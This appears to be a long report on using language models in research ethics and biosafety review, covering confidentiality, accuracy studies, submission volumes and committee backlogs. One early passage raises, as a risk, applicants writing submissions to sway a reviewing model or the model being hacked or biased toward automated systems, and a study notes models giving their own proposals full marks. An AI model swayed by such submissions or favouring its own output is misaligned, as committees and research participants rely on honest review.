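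Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a model could find similar projects the committee has already reviewed, which would help members treat the new one consistently. With good data and proper validation, it could also compare a proposed genetic modification with those in published work, so that the risk assessment takes account of actual results. Members would then have to check whether the earlier laboratory had the same facilities and used the organism in the same way. A model cannot replace the two outside members, who represent people living near the site.

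Some laboratories are beginning to automate experiments, and an IBC may have to review plans in which a robot controlled by a model handles the organism. Hosseini and colleagues ask what would happen if the reviewing model had been hacked or was biased in favour of other automated systems. An applicant could also write a submission to sway the reviewing model. Hosseini and colleagues cite no case of either in a committee's work, but these possibilities are good reasons for a person to read the original documents.

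For IACUCs, Hosseini and colleagues recommend a much smaller role, in which a model could help only with formatting and standard text about protections for a particular species. They think it cannot judge whether an experiment would stop early enough to spare an animal severe suffering, whether housing meets a species' needs, or what repeated major surgery would do to one animal. These judgments call for veterinary expertise and for weighing the animal's distress against the purpose of the study.

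Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether OpenAI's and Google's models could find common errors in animal protocols before human experts reviewed them. They report that the models had trouble with information in tables, including how pain, distress and drugs were classified. Those tables matter a great deal in an animal protocol, so a person would need to check them separately if a screening tool reads them badly.

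In a hypothetical protocol for testing a painkiller in mice, a model could flag that the text requests 60 mice while the statistical calculation calls for 48, or that the protocol describes surgery but gives no plan for pain relief afterwards. It could also flag a missing explanation of why the researchers cannot use cells instead of animals. If the explanation is there, someone who knows the field has to decide whether it is true. The committee must also decide whether the result would justify using any mice.

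Past decisions may be a poor guide to that last question. Hosseini and colleagues describe a review by Milford and colleagues, who found that animal committees vary widely in how they weigh harm against benefit and apply the 3Rs. Outcomes depended partly on who sat on the committee and how experienced they were. A model trained on one committee's decisions might therefore treat its former members' preferences as rules.

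### Who uses these tools now

In November 2025, Kusterbeck reported Seah's view that IRBs were not yet using generative AI in their reviews, though some were becoming more open to it. Seah expected commercial IRBs, companies that review studies for a fee, to be among the first because they have the means to build such systems quickly. Seah's account probably fit most university boards, but at least two organisations had already announced AI tools for the review process.

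*Rewriting the ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence* (Kombe, 2025) describes the system that most resembles Chat-IRB. Francis Kombe leads EthiXPERT, a South African organisation that added an AI model to RHInnO Ethics, an online system for managing ethics reviews. The model condenses trial documents, which can run to 1,000 pages or more, into 20-page summaries, identifies key issues and suggests a decision. Reviewers can accept, reject or change its suggestions, and the developers use the changes to improve the model. People make the final decision, but they may start from the model's summary and recommendation, the two outputs that most influence how they judge a submission.

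More than 30 committees in ten African countries use the RHInnO Ethics platform, though not necessarily its AI. Kombe reports that a complex protocol could take three years to gain approval before the platform existed and six months to a year with it. He estimates that the AI could reduce this to between one and four weeks. That last figure is a forecast from someone promoting his own team's product, so it is not evidence of what the AI has achieved.

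Univo IRB (2025), a commercial board, announced AI features for its OneVerse platform that September. The features take over administrative tasks, forecast how long reviews will take, and flag complex or ambiguous issues for members to discuss. The company claims that early users saw average turnaround times fall by up to 60% and that decisions became more consistent. It cites no study and describes no method for either claim, and "up to" describes only the best result. The announcement refers to "advanced AI algorithms" without specifying language models, so the features may not all be generative.

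University offices have started with smaller tasks. In December 2023, the IRB at the University of Texas at Arlington began a trial on the spreadsheet that its staff use to track pending submissions. A coordinator needed five to ten minutes to enter each protocol, and the office chose an internal task so that the trial would not disrupt researchers. Northeastern University's IRB office reported in December 2025 that it used AI every day to help draft feedback and other materials. Drafting feedback may be simple editing if a person has already identified the problem, but it is closer to reviewing if the model also finds the problem or proposes the remedy.

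Advarra, the largest commercial operator, has announced more groundwork than finished tools. Its *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) describes AI as becoming a routine part of preparing and reviewing research proposals. *The Next Generation of CIRBI, the Technology Powering Advarra's IRB* (Peterson, 2026) reports that Advarra's IRB oversees more than half of all industry trials. In summer 2026 the company launched a new version of its submission system, which it presents as a foundation for AI-powered workflows. The new features that Peterson lists are mainly better forms, notifications and tracking, and none involves a model reviewing a protocol. In an accompanying note, Advarra's chief research services officer promises that people will always make the decisions about ethics and participant protection.

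Commercial boards have a reason to move quickly because their customers want fast answers. In *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025), critics worry that these boards could put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. A shorter turnaround alone can't show whether that has happened, so a company would also have to report how many serious problems its reviewers found before and after they began using the AI tool.

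### Confidentiality and local hosting

A reviewer who uploads a protocol to a chatbot risks exposing another researcher's plans, and sometimes information about participants or staff. Hosseini and colleagues warn that it is unclear how long some commercial systems keep uploaded material or who can see it. Without a contract that covers these points, a committee cannot rule out that the developer will store a submission or use it to train future models.

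Animal protocols carry a particular risk because they often contain room numbers, staff names and the timing of procedures. Some animal research programmes face active threats, and a leak could help someone find the laboratory and the people who work there. Hosseini and colleagues stress that a private university system does not remove this risk. Sensitive details can remain in temporary files or system logs even when the developer does not use them for training.

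Running the model on the institution's own servers gives the office more control over the data, but it requires expertise, computing power and regular maintenance. Hosseini and colleagues think these demands could cancel the expected savings. An office of one person could hardly manage the work without help from a central IT department. Large commercial boards and shared national systems can spread the cost over many more reviews, which supports Seah's guess about who will adopt the technology first.

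Chat-IRB raises another difficulty because its design depends on old submissions, whose authors may never have agreed to this use. Kombe's team met the same problem when it sought training data for its model. The team wanted to run the model on the records without removing them from the committees' systems, but the records were so sensitive that it had to ask each committee for permission. Data protection rules also differed from country to country.

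The risk grows if the office lets applicants use the system, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest for screening drafts. A lecturer who asks how others handled recruitment might receive a passage from a colleague's unpublished protocol. The office could prevent much of this by giving applicants access only to policies and reserving the decision files for staff. But fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce fragments of their training text, so it would be safer to offer applicants a model that was never trained on the confidential files.

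### Learning from past decisions

Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on a board's history could preserve the board's mistakes. If past reviews excluded or rarely considered a certain group, the model may overlook risks to that group. If the board spent 20 years allowing lecturers to recruit their own students without question, the model could fail to flag the practice in the sleep study. A new member might question it, but the consistency check would flag her objection as a departure from precedent.

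Their reply is to select the training material carefully, test the model for bias, audit it after launch and correct it with feedback from a varied group of people. Seah adds in the SPIRIT interview that boards should say "decision summaries" instead of "precedents", so that nobody thinks earlier decisions are binding. A board should be free to depart from an old decision for good reasons and to disregard one it now considers mistaken. He recommends regular audits of the stored summaries. If the board keeps a biased decision as part of its history, it should attach a warning for the model and its users.

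This reply works better for retrieval than for fine-tuning. Staff can attach a warning that appears each time the system retrieves a decision, or they can delete the document. They cannot remove a decision from a fine-tuned model this way, because training has spread its influence across many internal numbers. They would usually have to retrain the model without it. Feedback from current reviewers corrects only the mistakes they recognise.

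Seah argues that a model nevertheless has an advantage over people, because its developers can monitor its output and retrain it, whereas a person who learns of their own bias may be unable to correct it. He is right that models are easier to test. An office could run the sleep study through the model 100 times, changing only whether the participants are students, employees or prisoners, and check whether the concerns in its output change as they should. A board could not do this, because its members would remember their earlier reviews. People would still have to decide whether any differences the test revealed were justified.

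Past decisions can be too cautious or too lenient. Seah suggests a national database of anonymised decision summaries from many boards, which could help identify such cases by showing what level of protection is usual for a given type of study. He also cautions that a decision that looks excessive from outside may suit local conditions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect differences between boards to persist most in social and behavioural research, where risks such as damage to a participant's reputation are hard to measure. A model might make one board's decisions more consistent over time without bringing them closer to those of other boards.

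A board's files also record its decisions far more fully than the studies' outcomes. If the board once approved a similar sleep study with no plan for the journey home and nobody crashed, the model would learn from an approval that may only have been lucky. An office could add the reports of unanticipated problems that institutions already collect, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues do not list among the training materials. Those reports might still show little about the board's own errors, because a harm during a study does not show that the board should have foreseen it. Seah asks how often anyone has attributed a participant's harm directly to something an IRB did or failed to do.

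## How well do language models find ethical and safety problems in protocols?

Reading a protocol for a committee takes several abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. In the psychology lecturer's sleep study, a model that reports that the protocol describes five nights is extracting information. To see that the submission contains no plan for getting exhausted students home, it has to notice an omission. To decide whether course credit puts too much pressure on students whose work the lecturer marks, it has to weigh the plan. The best evidence is on extraction. The evidence on omissions is mixed, and there is very little on weighing a plan. Most of the figures come from models released in 2024 or early 2025.

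### Extracting what is in the documents

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a mock protocol that Japan's health ministry publishes for training reviewers. The protocol describes a trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab in patients with advanced tumours and no standard treatment left. The team asked each model ten times for the study's objectives and background, its design, and the risks and benefits for participants. GPT-4o gave the objectives and background fully correctly in eight runs and GPT-4 in three, and their other answers on this item were partly correct. Both models gave the design, risks and benefits correctly in every run.

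All the runs used the same protocol, so they show how consistent a model's answers are, but much less about how it would handle a different protocol. One researcher graded every answer, and the team did not compare the results with a committee's review. The prompts that produced perfect scores on risks and benefits also made the task easier by specifying which numbered sections to read. When the team told GPT-4o only to act as an IRB reviewer and extract the benefits, it listed three to eight, compared with two in every run under the detailed prompt. The extra items included compensation for health risks and protection of personal information, which are safeguards. A board that counted them as benefits would overstate the trial's benefits when weighing them against its risks.

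Some answers also shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". "BS" marks a biosimilar, another manufacturer's close copy of the original drug, so these answers named a different product from the one the patients would receive.

Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, gave GPT-4o the protocols and statistical plans of 15 trials, with a median length of 178 pages. They asked it for nine basic facts about each trial, such as the disease, the comparison group and the number of participants. One of the researchers checked the answers against the protocols and found about 95% of them correct.

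The errors differed in how easily a reader could catch them. GPT-4o could not find the sample size of one trial, which was 34,000, but its answer made the gap obvious. It also placed a single-site American study in Japan, probably because the study recruited healthy adults of Japanese descent, and a reader could not have spotted that error from the answer alone. For the statistical plan of a cancer trial, GPT-4o's answer was that an independent committee would assess whether tumours had responded. This came from an outdated version of the plan, and the updated version gave the job to the investigators. Shin and colleagues point out that a human reviewer might make the same mistake. A person checking the model's summary could therefore easily miss it.

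Accuracy was lower on a task that requires closer reading. Amugongo and colleagues tested models on the data-reuse terms in consent forms. GPT-4.1's accuracy averaged 79.6% when the software split the forms into 500-token passages and 81.6% with 2,000-token passages. Longer passages probably help because they are more likely to keep a permission together with the exception that limits it.

A protocol's file format and layout also affect how well a model reviews it. Fukataki and colleagues found that ChatGPT handled PDF files poorly when they had a complex structure or stored text as images, and that its output became more stable once they had converted the files to Word and standardised the headings. An office could require applicants to submit Word files with standard headings. Tables in animal protocols might still cause problems, as they did in the Pittsburgh test.

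### Finding what is missing

When a protocol omits something, the model has no passage to retrieve. To detect the omission, it needs a list of what the protocol should contain, either in the prompt or from its training.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot with 32 standard queries about each information sheet. Two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude was the most accurate, found the most departures from the official guidance and hallucinated least. The reviewers rated 77.6% of its answers "very good", against 56.7% for GPT-4o and 45.2% for Copilot. Claude was also the fastest, taking about 7 minutes compared with 14 and 23 for the other two.

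Most of the 32 queries asked the model whether an element was present and to quote it. Some checked only clerical details, such as whether the sheet defined every abbreviation and used British spelling. One asked the model to extract the section on potential risks. None asked whether that section was complete, so a sheet that left out the painkiller's interaction with sleeping pills could still pass.

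Models did far worse when researchers asked them for an overall mark. Hauptman, Copley and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, had ten models each write a proposal for a study of light therapy for psoriasis in patients with different skin colours. Six physicians and the same ten models then scored these proposals, and one written by people, from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for comprehensiveness, which depended on whether the required sections were present and complete.

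On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' marks averaged 1.9 points higher than the physicians'. Every model gave DeepSeek R1's proposal a 5 for comprehensiveness, while the physicians' average was 3.3. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet's proposal, which the physicians gave 1.8 for comprehensiveness and the models marked about three points higher. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that the models could not detect that entire sections were missing. Seven of the ten models also gave their own proposals full marks on both measures, which is consistent with the earlier concern about applicants and committees using similar models.

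The study has a flaw that probably makes the models look better than they were. Everyone received the proposals in the same order, with the human one last. Hauptman and colleagues think the physicians would have marked the models' proposals more harshly if they had seen the human one first, which would have widened the gap.

Models checked an information sheet reasonably well but overlooked a missing section in a seven-page proposal. The materials and models differed, but the wording of the task probably also affected the results. A model asked about one element has to quote it or report that it is missing, whereas a model asked for a mark out of five can give a plausible number without looking for that element. A test in which four models answered questions about seven validated case studies is consistent with this explanation. With a single prompt, the models were weak in some cases on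 whether a placebo was suitable, what could harm participants and how to reduce the risk, but they improved with several prompts. This improvement may be hard to reproduce in an office, because a reviewer has to suspect a gap before asking a follow-up question about it.

Chatbots can also be unreliable on questions that a clear rule answers. In 2024, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ten IRB scenarios to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the chatbots identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and none dealt consistently with quorum, which a US board can look up in the Common Rule. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan compared the output with guidelines on good clinical practice, though Hosseini and colleagues object that the pair did not evaluate its quality. Retrieval would probably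 fix the quorum problem now, since the office could supply the rule to the model.

The most encouraging result comes from a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about beauty products made by or for young girls and study how their language had changed. Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, asked two trained ethicists to review the proposal and ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on it five times each. All ten model reports included the three issues that both ethicists raised: privacy, the vulnerability of the children and bias in the data collection. All ten also discussed whether going without informed consent could be justified, which only one ethicist did.

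The prompt helped the models by listing seven common categories of ethical concern, including privacy, vulnerable populations and informed consent. The ethicists had the same list but went further beyond it. One asked whether the study counted as research on human subjects at all, and the other raised the environmental impact of the AI tools. Neither point was on the list or in any of the ten model reports. The first could matter a great deal because it determines whether the proposal needs IRB review. The model reports also included some concerns that both ethicists had left out, such as how the team would keep its data secure.

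EthicAlly did well in its first test, but that test used invented proposals, which tend to be short and to contain one problem that their author had in mind. A harder test would delete one known drug interaction from every document in a real 178-page protocol and check whether a model detects the omission. None of these studies ran such a test, although omissions of this kind are the errors most likely to injure someone.

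For biosafety, Hosseini and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which models troubleshot microbiology procedures, possibly better than experienced microbiologists. Such knowledge should help a model recognise a hazardous step. However, troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed, while a biosafety committee has to consider what would happen if it succeeded and the organism escaped. Those results therefore can't replace a test on biosafety submissions with known faults in their containment plans.

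### Weighing the plan

An ethics review must weigh issues as well as list them. Hey and colleagues recorded whether each report raised an issue but did not score how well it judged the issue's importance. Their results therefore show that the models could name the topics of an ethics review, but not whether they could tell a fatal objection from a minor one.

Each of the ten reports listed between six and nine issues, with an average of 7.6 for both models. Hey and colleagues suspect that this number reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than the proposal itself, so it calls for some caution. They also stress that a good review might list no issues if the study raises none. A board that receives about eight concerns for every submission still has to judge how much each one matters.

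Shin and colleagues came closer to testing judgment by asking GPT-4o to assess each trial's statistical plan against the FDA's guidance. The assessments included, for example, praise for plans that fixed their outcomes in advance and criticism of some that gave too little detail on sensitivity analyses, which check whether a result survives different assumptions. They then had two models, ChatGPT itself and xAI's Grok, grade these assessments. ChatGPT gave 95% of the available points for clinical interpretability and Grok gave 53.3%. For constructive recommendations, the scores were 93.3% and 68.3%. Grades that differ by about 40 points on the same texts are not good evidence that the advice was sound.

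In *Mirror*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to build a system that can weigh ethical considerations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 41,000 questions with worked reasoning and answers, most of which other models generated from books, papers, regulations and expert statements. For full-board studies, several copies of the model play committee experts, a secretary and the investigator. They debate the protocol under ten ethical headings and produce a joint assessment. Ding and colleagues claim large gains over general models in the quality, consistency and professionalism of the reviews.

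A system that beats other models can still fall short of a competent board. Mirror's simulated debate lacks much of what makes a real one useful, because its experts all run on the same or closely related models and may share a blind spot, whereas a nurse and a statistician on a board know different things. For expedited review, Mirror checks the submission against a set of rules, on the grounds that this route depends on well-defined criteria rather than deliberation. That is only partly true, because someone must first judge that the risk is minimal, as the sleep study showed.

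*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* tests more recent models on 60 ethical dilemmas from medical practice, written by its researchers. They put each dilemma three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other main models. Each model had to answer yes or no to a proposed action and state its confidence. The design measures whether a model gives the same answer each time and whether different models agree, but not whether they are right. A short dilemma with a yes-or-no answer is also much simpler than a protocol. Still, an office choosing between two models would want to know whether they tend to favor different answers, since its choice could then influence the advice that members receive.

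### The age of the models

Most of these tests include GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 and is now more than two years old. Research takes time to publish, so even a recent paper may test older models. Hauptman and colleagues published in January 2026, but the models they tested included GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1. Even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025 and have successors.

The old failures therefore do not show that a current model would fail in the same way. Extraction has probably improved most. Fukataki and colleagues saw a clear difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Amugongo and colleagues found GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o at picking out further restrictive wording in consent forms. Newer models should misplace trial sites and miss sample sizes less often, but how much less often needs to be tested. Tests on public protocols may overstate a model's ability if its training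 data included the same documents.

It is harder to guess whether models still mark too generously. In the 2026 work on CARIS, a model credited more checklist items in the papers it examined than a person did, which gives some reason to think they do. Other limits, such as having no first-hand knowledge of a laboratory and its staff, have little to do with a model's age.

It is also unclear how well products built on these models work. Hosseini and colleagues mention IRB Reviewer Helper, a ChatGPT application that purportedly supports reviews, and report that nobody had published an assessment of whether such tools are valid or reliable. A developer may also replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. An office that relies on such a product would benefit from keeping a fixed set of test protocols and rerunning them after every update.

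### Why there is no agreed answer key

A test of extraction can be scored against the document itself. Scoring a model on omissions and weighing requires a decision about what a good reviewer should have found, and good reviewers disagree. In Hey and colleagues' study, two ethicists reviewed the same proposal with the same instructions. One raised five issues and the other ten, and only three were on both lists. The university's IRB had classed the proposed study as exempt after its staff confirmed that precautions were in place. Most of the models' concerns look like false alarms when scored against the IRB's decision, but many are correct when scored against the longer human review.

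Fukataki and colleagues cite research on IRBs, including a 2011 systematic review by Abbott and Grady, as evidence that committees also vary considerably in the changes they request and the time they take. In Japan, some boards organise their comments under headings such as design and risk, while others may write little more than "no issues". A researcher using those comments as an answer key could not tell whether a short one meant that the reviewer had found no problems or had hardly examined the protocol.

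Past decisions are still the most convenient standard, as in the plan for Chat-IRB, but agreement with them measures conformity as well as quality. Suppose a board got ten of 100 cases wrong. A model that copies the board perfectly scores 100%, while one that gets every case right scores 90%. High agreement may also be easy to achieve. If the board eventually approved 95 of the 100 studies, a program that always printed "approve" would agree with it 95% of the time. Very low agreement would still be a bad sign, since boards are presumably right more often than not. Above a certain level, though, a higher score may only mean that the model copies the board more closely.

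Shin and colleagues took all 15 of their protocols from a trial registry. They acknowledge that protocols a reviewer had first rejected or sent back for revision would have better tested whether the model could detect non-compliance, but those drafts usually stay confidential. Fukataki and colleagues used mock protocols, partly because uploading real ones to a commercial chatbot would have been inappropriate. The mock protocols came with the ministry's mock reviews, but nobody had verified those reviews, so the team could not treat them as correct.

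Researchers can make an answer key by planting flaws in sound protocols, but this tests the model only on flaws they thought of planting. They could also ask several experienced reviewers to read each protocol independently and then discuss their differences. It is reasonable to expect the model to find concerns that most of the reviewers share, but it should not be penalized for raising or missing concerns that divide them. This method is expensive and would still miss any hazard that all the reviewers overlooked. Using both methods would measure the model's performance much better than comparing its findings with those of a single board.

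### What an accuracy figure means for an office

Suppose an office has such a key and knows that 10 of its next 100 protocols are seriously flawed. It uses a model that flags 80% of the flawed protocols (its sensitivity) and 10% of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). These figures are invented, and the 80% is unrelated to GPT-4o's eight correct runs out of ten, which measured extraction.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
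|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The model flags 17 protocols, of which 8 are flawed. Slightly more than half of its flags are wrong, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because there are nine times as many sound protocols as flawed ones. The flags are still useful, since nearly half of the flagged protocols are flawed, compared with a tenth of all the protocols. The office therefore has good reason to give those 17 to its most experienced readers.

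The danger is in the protocols the model passed. Only 2 of these 83 are flawed, or about one in 40, so a busy office will be tempted to read them quickly. Whether people read less carefully after a model has passed a protocol is a separate question, but if they do, the two flawed protocols will get less attention than they would have without the model. The flaws it misses are also unlikely to be random. If the model misses hazards that the submission doesn't mention, protocols with those hazards will accumulate among the ones that look safe.

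The results also depend on how common serious flaws are. If only 2 protocols in 100 are flawed, then out of 1,000 the same model will flag 16 of the 20 flawed ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only about one warning in seven will be correct. Staff who keep opening flagged protocols and finding nothing may start to ignore the flags. A commercial board with experienced sponsors and a university office with many student projects could therefore get very different results from the same tool.

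An office can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how serious a concern must be before the model flags it. Hey and colleagues' test had no such threshold, and every report listed at least six issues. If the office treated any issue as a flag, a model like that might flag all 100 protocols. Its sensitivity would be perfect, but it would not help the office decide which protocols to read first. With a stricter threshold, the model would pass more of the sound protocols, but also some of the flawed ones.

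Measuring sensitivity takes more flawed protocols than most offices will have. If a model catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the tool could still be missing more than half of the serious problems. If it catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between about 71% and 87%. An office where one protocol in ten is flawed would have to collect about 1,000 submissions to find those 100, and people would have to read all of them carefully enough to identify the flawed ones. Few offices could do this alone, but several could pool their protocols if they agreed on confidentiality and on what counts as a serious flaw.

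## What happens to a committee when proposals become cheap to write?

When a model drafts a protocol in an afternoon, reviewers still have the same amount of time to read it. If faster drafting leads researchers to submit more studies, committees will fall behind or read less carefully. Several committees publish counts that give some idea of whether this has begun.

### Submissions so far

The counts for 2024 and 2025 do not show a general surge in proposals. The largest set comes from the United Kingdom, where committees gave final opinions on 5,276 studies in 2018 but only 3,869 in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026). The authority attributes the fall to a shift towards large multi-site studies and to changes in student research. In 2025 the number rose by 3.1%, to 3,990. Drafting tools may have contributed to the rise, but the government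 was also trying to attract clinical trials. Applications to the medicines regulator rose by 9% between January and November, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical trial applications increased by almost 10% in 2025, MHRA data show* (2026).

Other committees report mixed trends. The University of Lübeck's *Jahresbericht Ethik-Kommission 2025* gives 471 new applications, level with the year before. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* reports a 10% increase at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. Berlin's state committee issued 542 opinions in 2025, up from 213 in 2024, but the Landesamt für Gesundheit und Soziales' *Tätigkeitsbericht Ethik-Kommission Berlin 2025* does not explain the increase. A change in the law can also change a committee's count substantially. In Saxony, the number of drug trials that the committee led fell from 43 to 27 after a new federal committee took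 over some of the work, according to the Sächsische Landesärztekammer, the state's medical association.

Zurich comes closest to the pattern that easier drafting might produce. Its committee received 718 applications in 2023, 878 in 2024 and 889 in 2025, according to Kantonale Ethikkommission Zürich's *Das Wichtigste in Kürze*. Most of the growth in 2024 was in studies that reuse existing data or samples, which rose from 298 to 413. These studies need little beyond a written plan and permission to use the material, so easier writing should affect them first. But they fell to 388 in 2025, when the models were better, and the committee does not mention AI as a cause.

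None of these counts runs past early 2026, so they would not show any rise since then. The Health Research Authority's *Performance report* (2026) forecasts "rising volumes and complexity of applications".

### What happened to funders

The clearest evidence that language models can increase the number of proposals comes from grant applications. In July 2025, NIH announced in notice NOT-OD-25-132 that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its review process. The cap covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. NIH also does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas.

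The cap began with the September 25, 2025 deadline. Ohio State University told its researchers that applications from earlier that year did not count and that the full calendar-year limit started in January 2026. The cap remains in effect, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The first full year ends in December, so nobody can yet compare a whole year under the cap with one before it. NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few investigators, since not many average more than six applications a year. NIH's evidence therefore concerns a few extreme applicants and doesn't show that the typical researcher is applying more often.

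Independent Research Fund Denmark also received a record number of applications in 2025. The Swedish Research Council handled 5,898 in 2024 and 7,456 in 2025, a rise of 26%, according to its *Statistics 2024* and *Statistics 2025*. Neither funder attributes the increase to AI. The Swedish council also awarded more money, about 5.6 billion kronor, up from 4.5 billion, so larger or additional calls could explain much of its increase.

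Chatbots can increase a public body's workload without drafting anything. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54% in 2025, partly because AI tools suggested the office to people seeking help with the EU administration, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026). A committee could get extra work in the same way when a student applies for ethical approval of her survey on a chatbot's advice, and it should probably welcome that work.

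Grant counts are a poor guide to what committees will receive. A grant applicant needs only an idea and the time to write it up, but a protocol usually reaches a committee because somebody intends to do the study. The surgeon with the painkiller trial needs money, nurses and patients who are about to have a knee replaced, and drafting faster gives her none of these. A funder that receives twice as many applications but has the same budget will not pay for twice as many studies, so most of the extra proposals will not reach a committee. Paper counts are an even worse guide, because a researcher can write several papers from one dataset after a single approval, or write one that needs no approval.

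The argument is weaker for research that has always taken little effort to carry out, such as online surveys, student projects and studies of existing records. Writing is a larger share of the work in these projects, and some boards review many of them. At UCCS, students led 355 of the 672 active protocols in fiscal 2025. A board like that is more exposed to the effects of easier writing than one that mainly reviews drug trials.

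### Studies that an AI system designed

A system that proposes its own experiments could also remove the limit set by the number of researchers with ideas. Explore Science, a company in Brisbane, has tried this with human participants. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Virtuous Machines*, describes a set of cooperating AI agents that produced three psychology studies, from hypothesis to finished manuscript. Several of the researchers work for the company.

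The team gave the system two existing tests and a questionnaire. One test measured how precisely people remember what they have just seen, the other how well they rotate objects in their minds, and the questionnaire asked how vivid their mental images are. Working only with these, the system searched the literature, chose a hypothesis, calculated how many participants it needed and wrote a detailed plan. It then wrote the code to set up recruitment on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for payment. A complete study took 17 hours of processing on average and cost about $114 in computing.

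The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee approved the work, and the system could use only the tools that the approval covered. A person checked the settings and launched the study by hand, although the software could have opened recruitment itself with a single command. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants while the study ran. The first study recruited 288 people, of whom 277 provided usable data, and found no correlation between performance on the two tests.

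The other two studies recruited no participants. The system formed new hypotheses and tested them on the data from the first study. It had calculated that these two studies needed 120 and 566 participants, so the third study went ahead with about half the number the system had planned.

Paying participants cost about $4,500, roughly 40 times as much as the computing. Free computing would have made the first study only about 2.5% cheaper, and less than that if the experimenters' time were counted. This supports the view that making proposals easier to write won't produce an equal number of new experiments on people. But the second and third studies avoided the main expense by reusing the data.

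They also show why many proposals could fall under one approval. The risk to a participant in such a study depends on what she has to do, what she agreed to and what happens to her data, and a new hypothesis need not change these. A committee could approve the tests, consent form and recruitment method once, and a system could then use them to examine dozens of hypotheses. Later analyses of data without names might not need a new submission, depending on local rules and the original consent. The number of studies could rise sharply while the committee's count stayed flat, which is another reason to read the counts with caution.

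When a board grants broad approval, it can't judge how important the knowledge from each study would be, because nobody has yet proposed the hypotheses. If the third study had come to a board separately, a statistician might have asked why it should go ahead at half its planned size. The answer mattered little to the participants because the data already existed. It would have mattered more if the system had recruited 277 new people for a study that its own calculation showed to be too small.

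This is possible much less often in clinical and biosafety research. A new hypothesis about a painkiller often means testing a new dose or a different group of patients, and changing one gene in a virus can change how dangerous it is. A system that proposed 50 such experiments would give the committee close to 50 separate risks to assess.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose a committee can finish an average of 20 protocols a month, taking them one at a time in the order they arrive. If submissions arrive at random and review times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, the long-run average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (20 − arrivals per month) months.

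| Arrivals per month | Share of capacity | Average time to decision | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 month | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 month | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 month | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 month | 19 |
| 22 | 110% | Keeps rising | Grows by about 2 a month |

Going from 16 arrivals to 19 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the average time. The delay comes from uneven arrivals. In a quiet week the reviewers run out of protocols, and they cannot save the spare hours for a busy one. A committee closer to its limit has fewer quiet weeks to catch up. At 22 arrivals it never catches up, and its backlog grows by about 24 protocols a year.

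The same percentage increase can therefore cause a short delay at one committee and a much longer one at another. A 10% rise, like the one at UCCS, takes a committee from 16 arrivals to 17.6 and lengthens the average time from 0.25 to about 0.42 months. A committee that already receives 18 would go to 19.8, and its average time would eventually rise from 0.5 to 5 months.

Longer reviews can have the same effect without any extra submissions. If a committee can do 20 full readings a month, receives 16 protocols, and has to read one in four twice, it has no spare capacity. Polished drafts that nobody has thought through could easily lead to these second readings, because their problems emerge only when reviewers start asking questions.

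The formula only approximates real committees, because many meet once a month, submissions bunch around grant deadlines and the end of term, and staff work late when the pile grows. Zurich's experience also suggests that delays may build up in the office before they reach the full committee. Kantonale Ethikkommission Zürich's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) gives a median of 62 days to a first decision on single-site studies, against a limit of 37. Most of the late decisions were on the simplified routes, where the full committee does not meet. Decisions under the ordinary procedure were generally on time. The office checks every application first, and the committee attributes the delays to having too few office staff for the number and complexity of the applications.

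At Mount Sinai in New York, the number of active studies rose by about 7% from 2023 to 2024. Over the same period, the average time for a first full-board review rose from 59 to 77 days, according to the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB 2024 Annual Dashboard*. The median rose only from 55 to 59 days, so a few very slow reviews probably account for much of the change. A crowded queue could produce these figures, but so could staff turnover or a few difficult trials.

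### Reading faster

A committee can also prevent a backlog by spending less time on each protocol. If its members have 60 hours a month in total, they can spend three hours on each of 20 protocols, about 2 hours 44 minutes on each of 22, or an hour and a half on each of 40. The board in the example could keep its decision times steady as submissions doubled, and applicants would see no difference.

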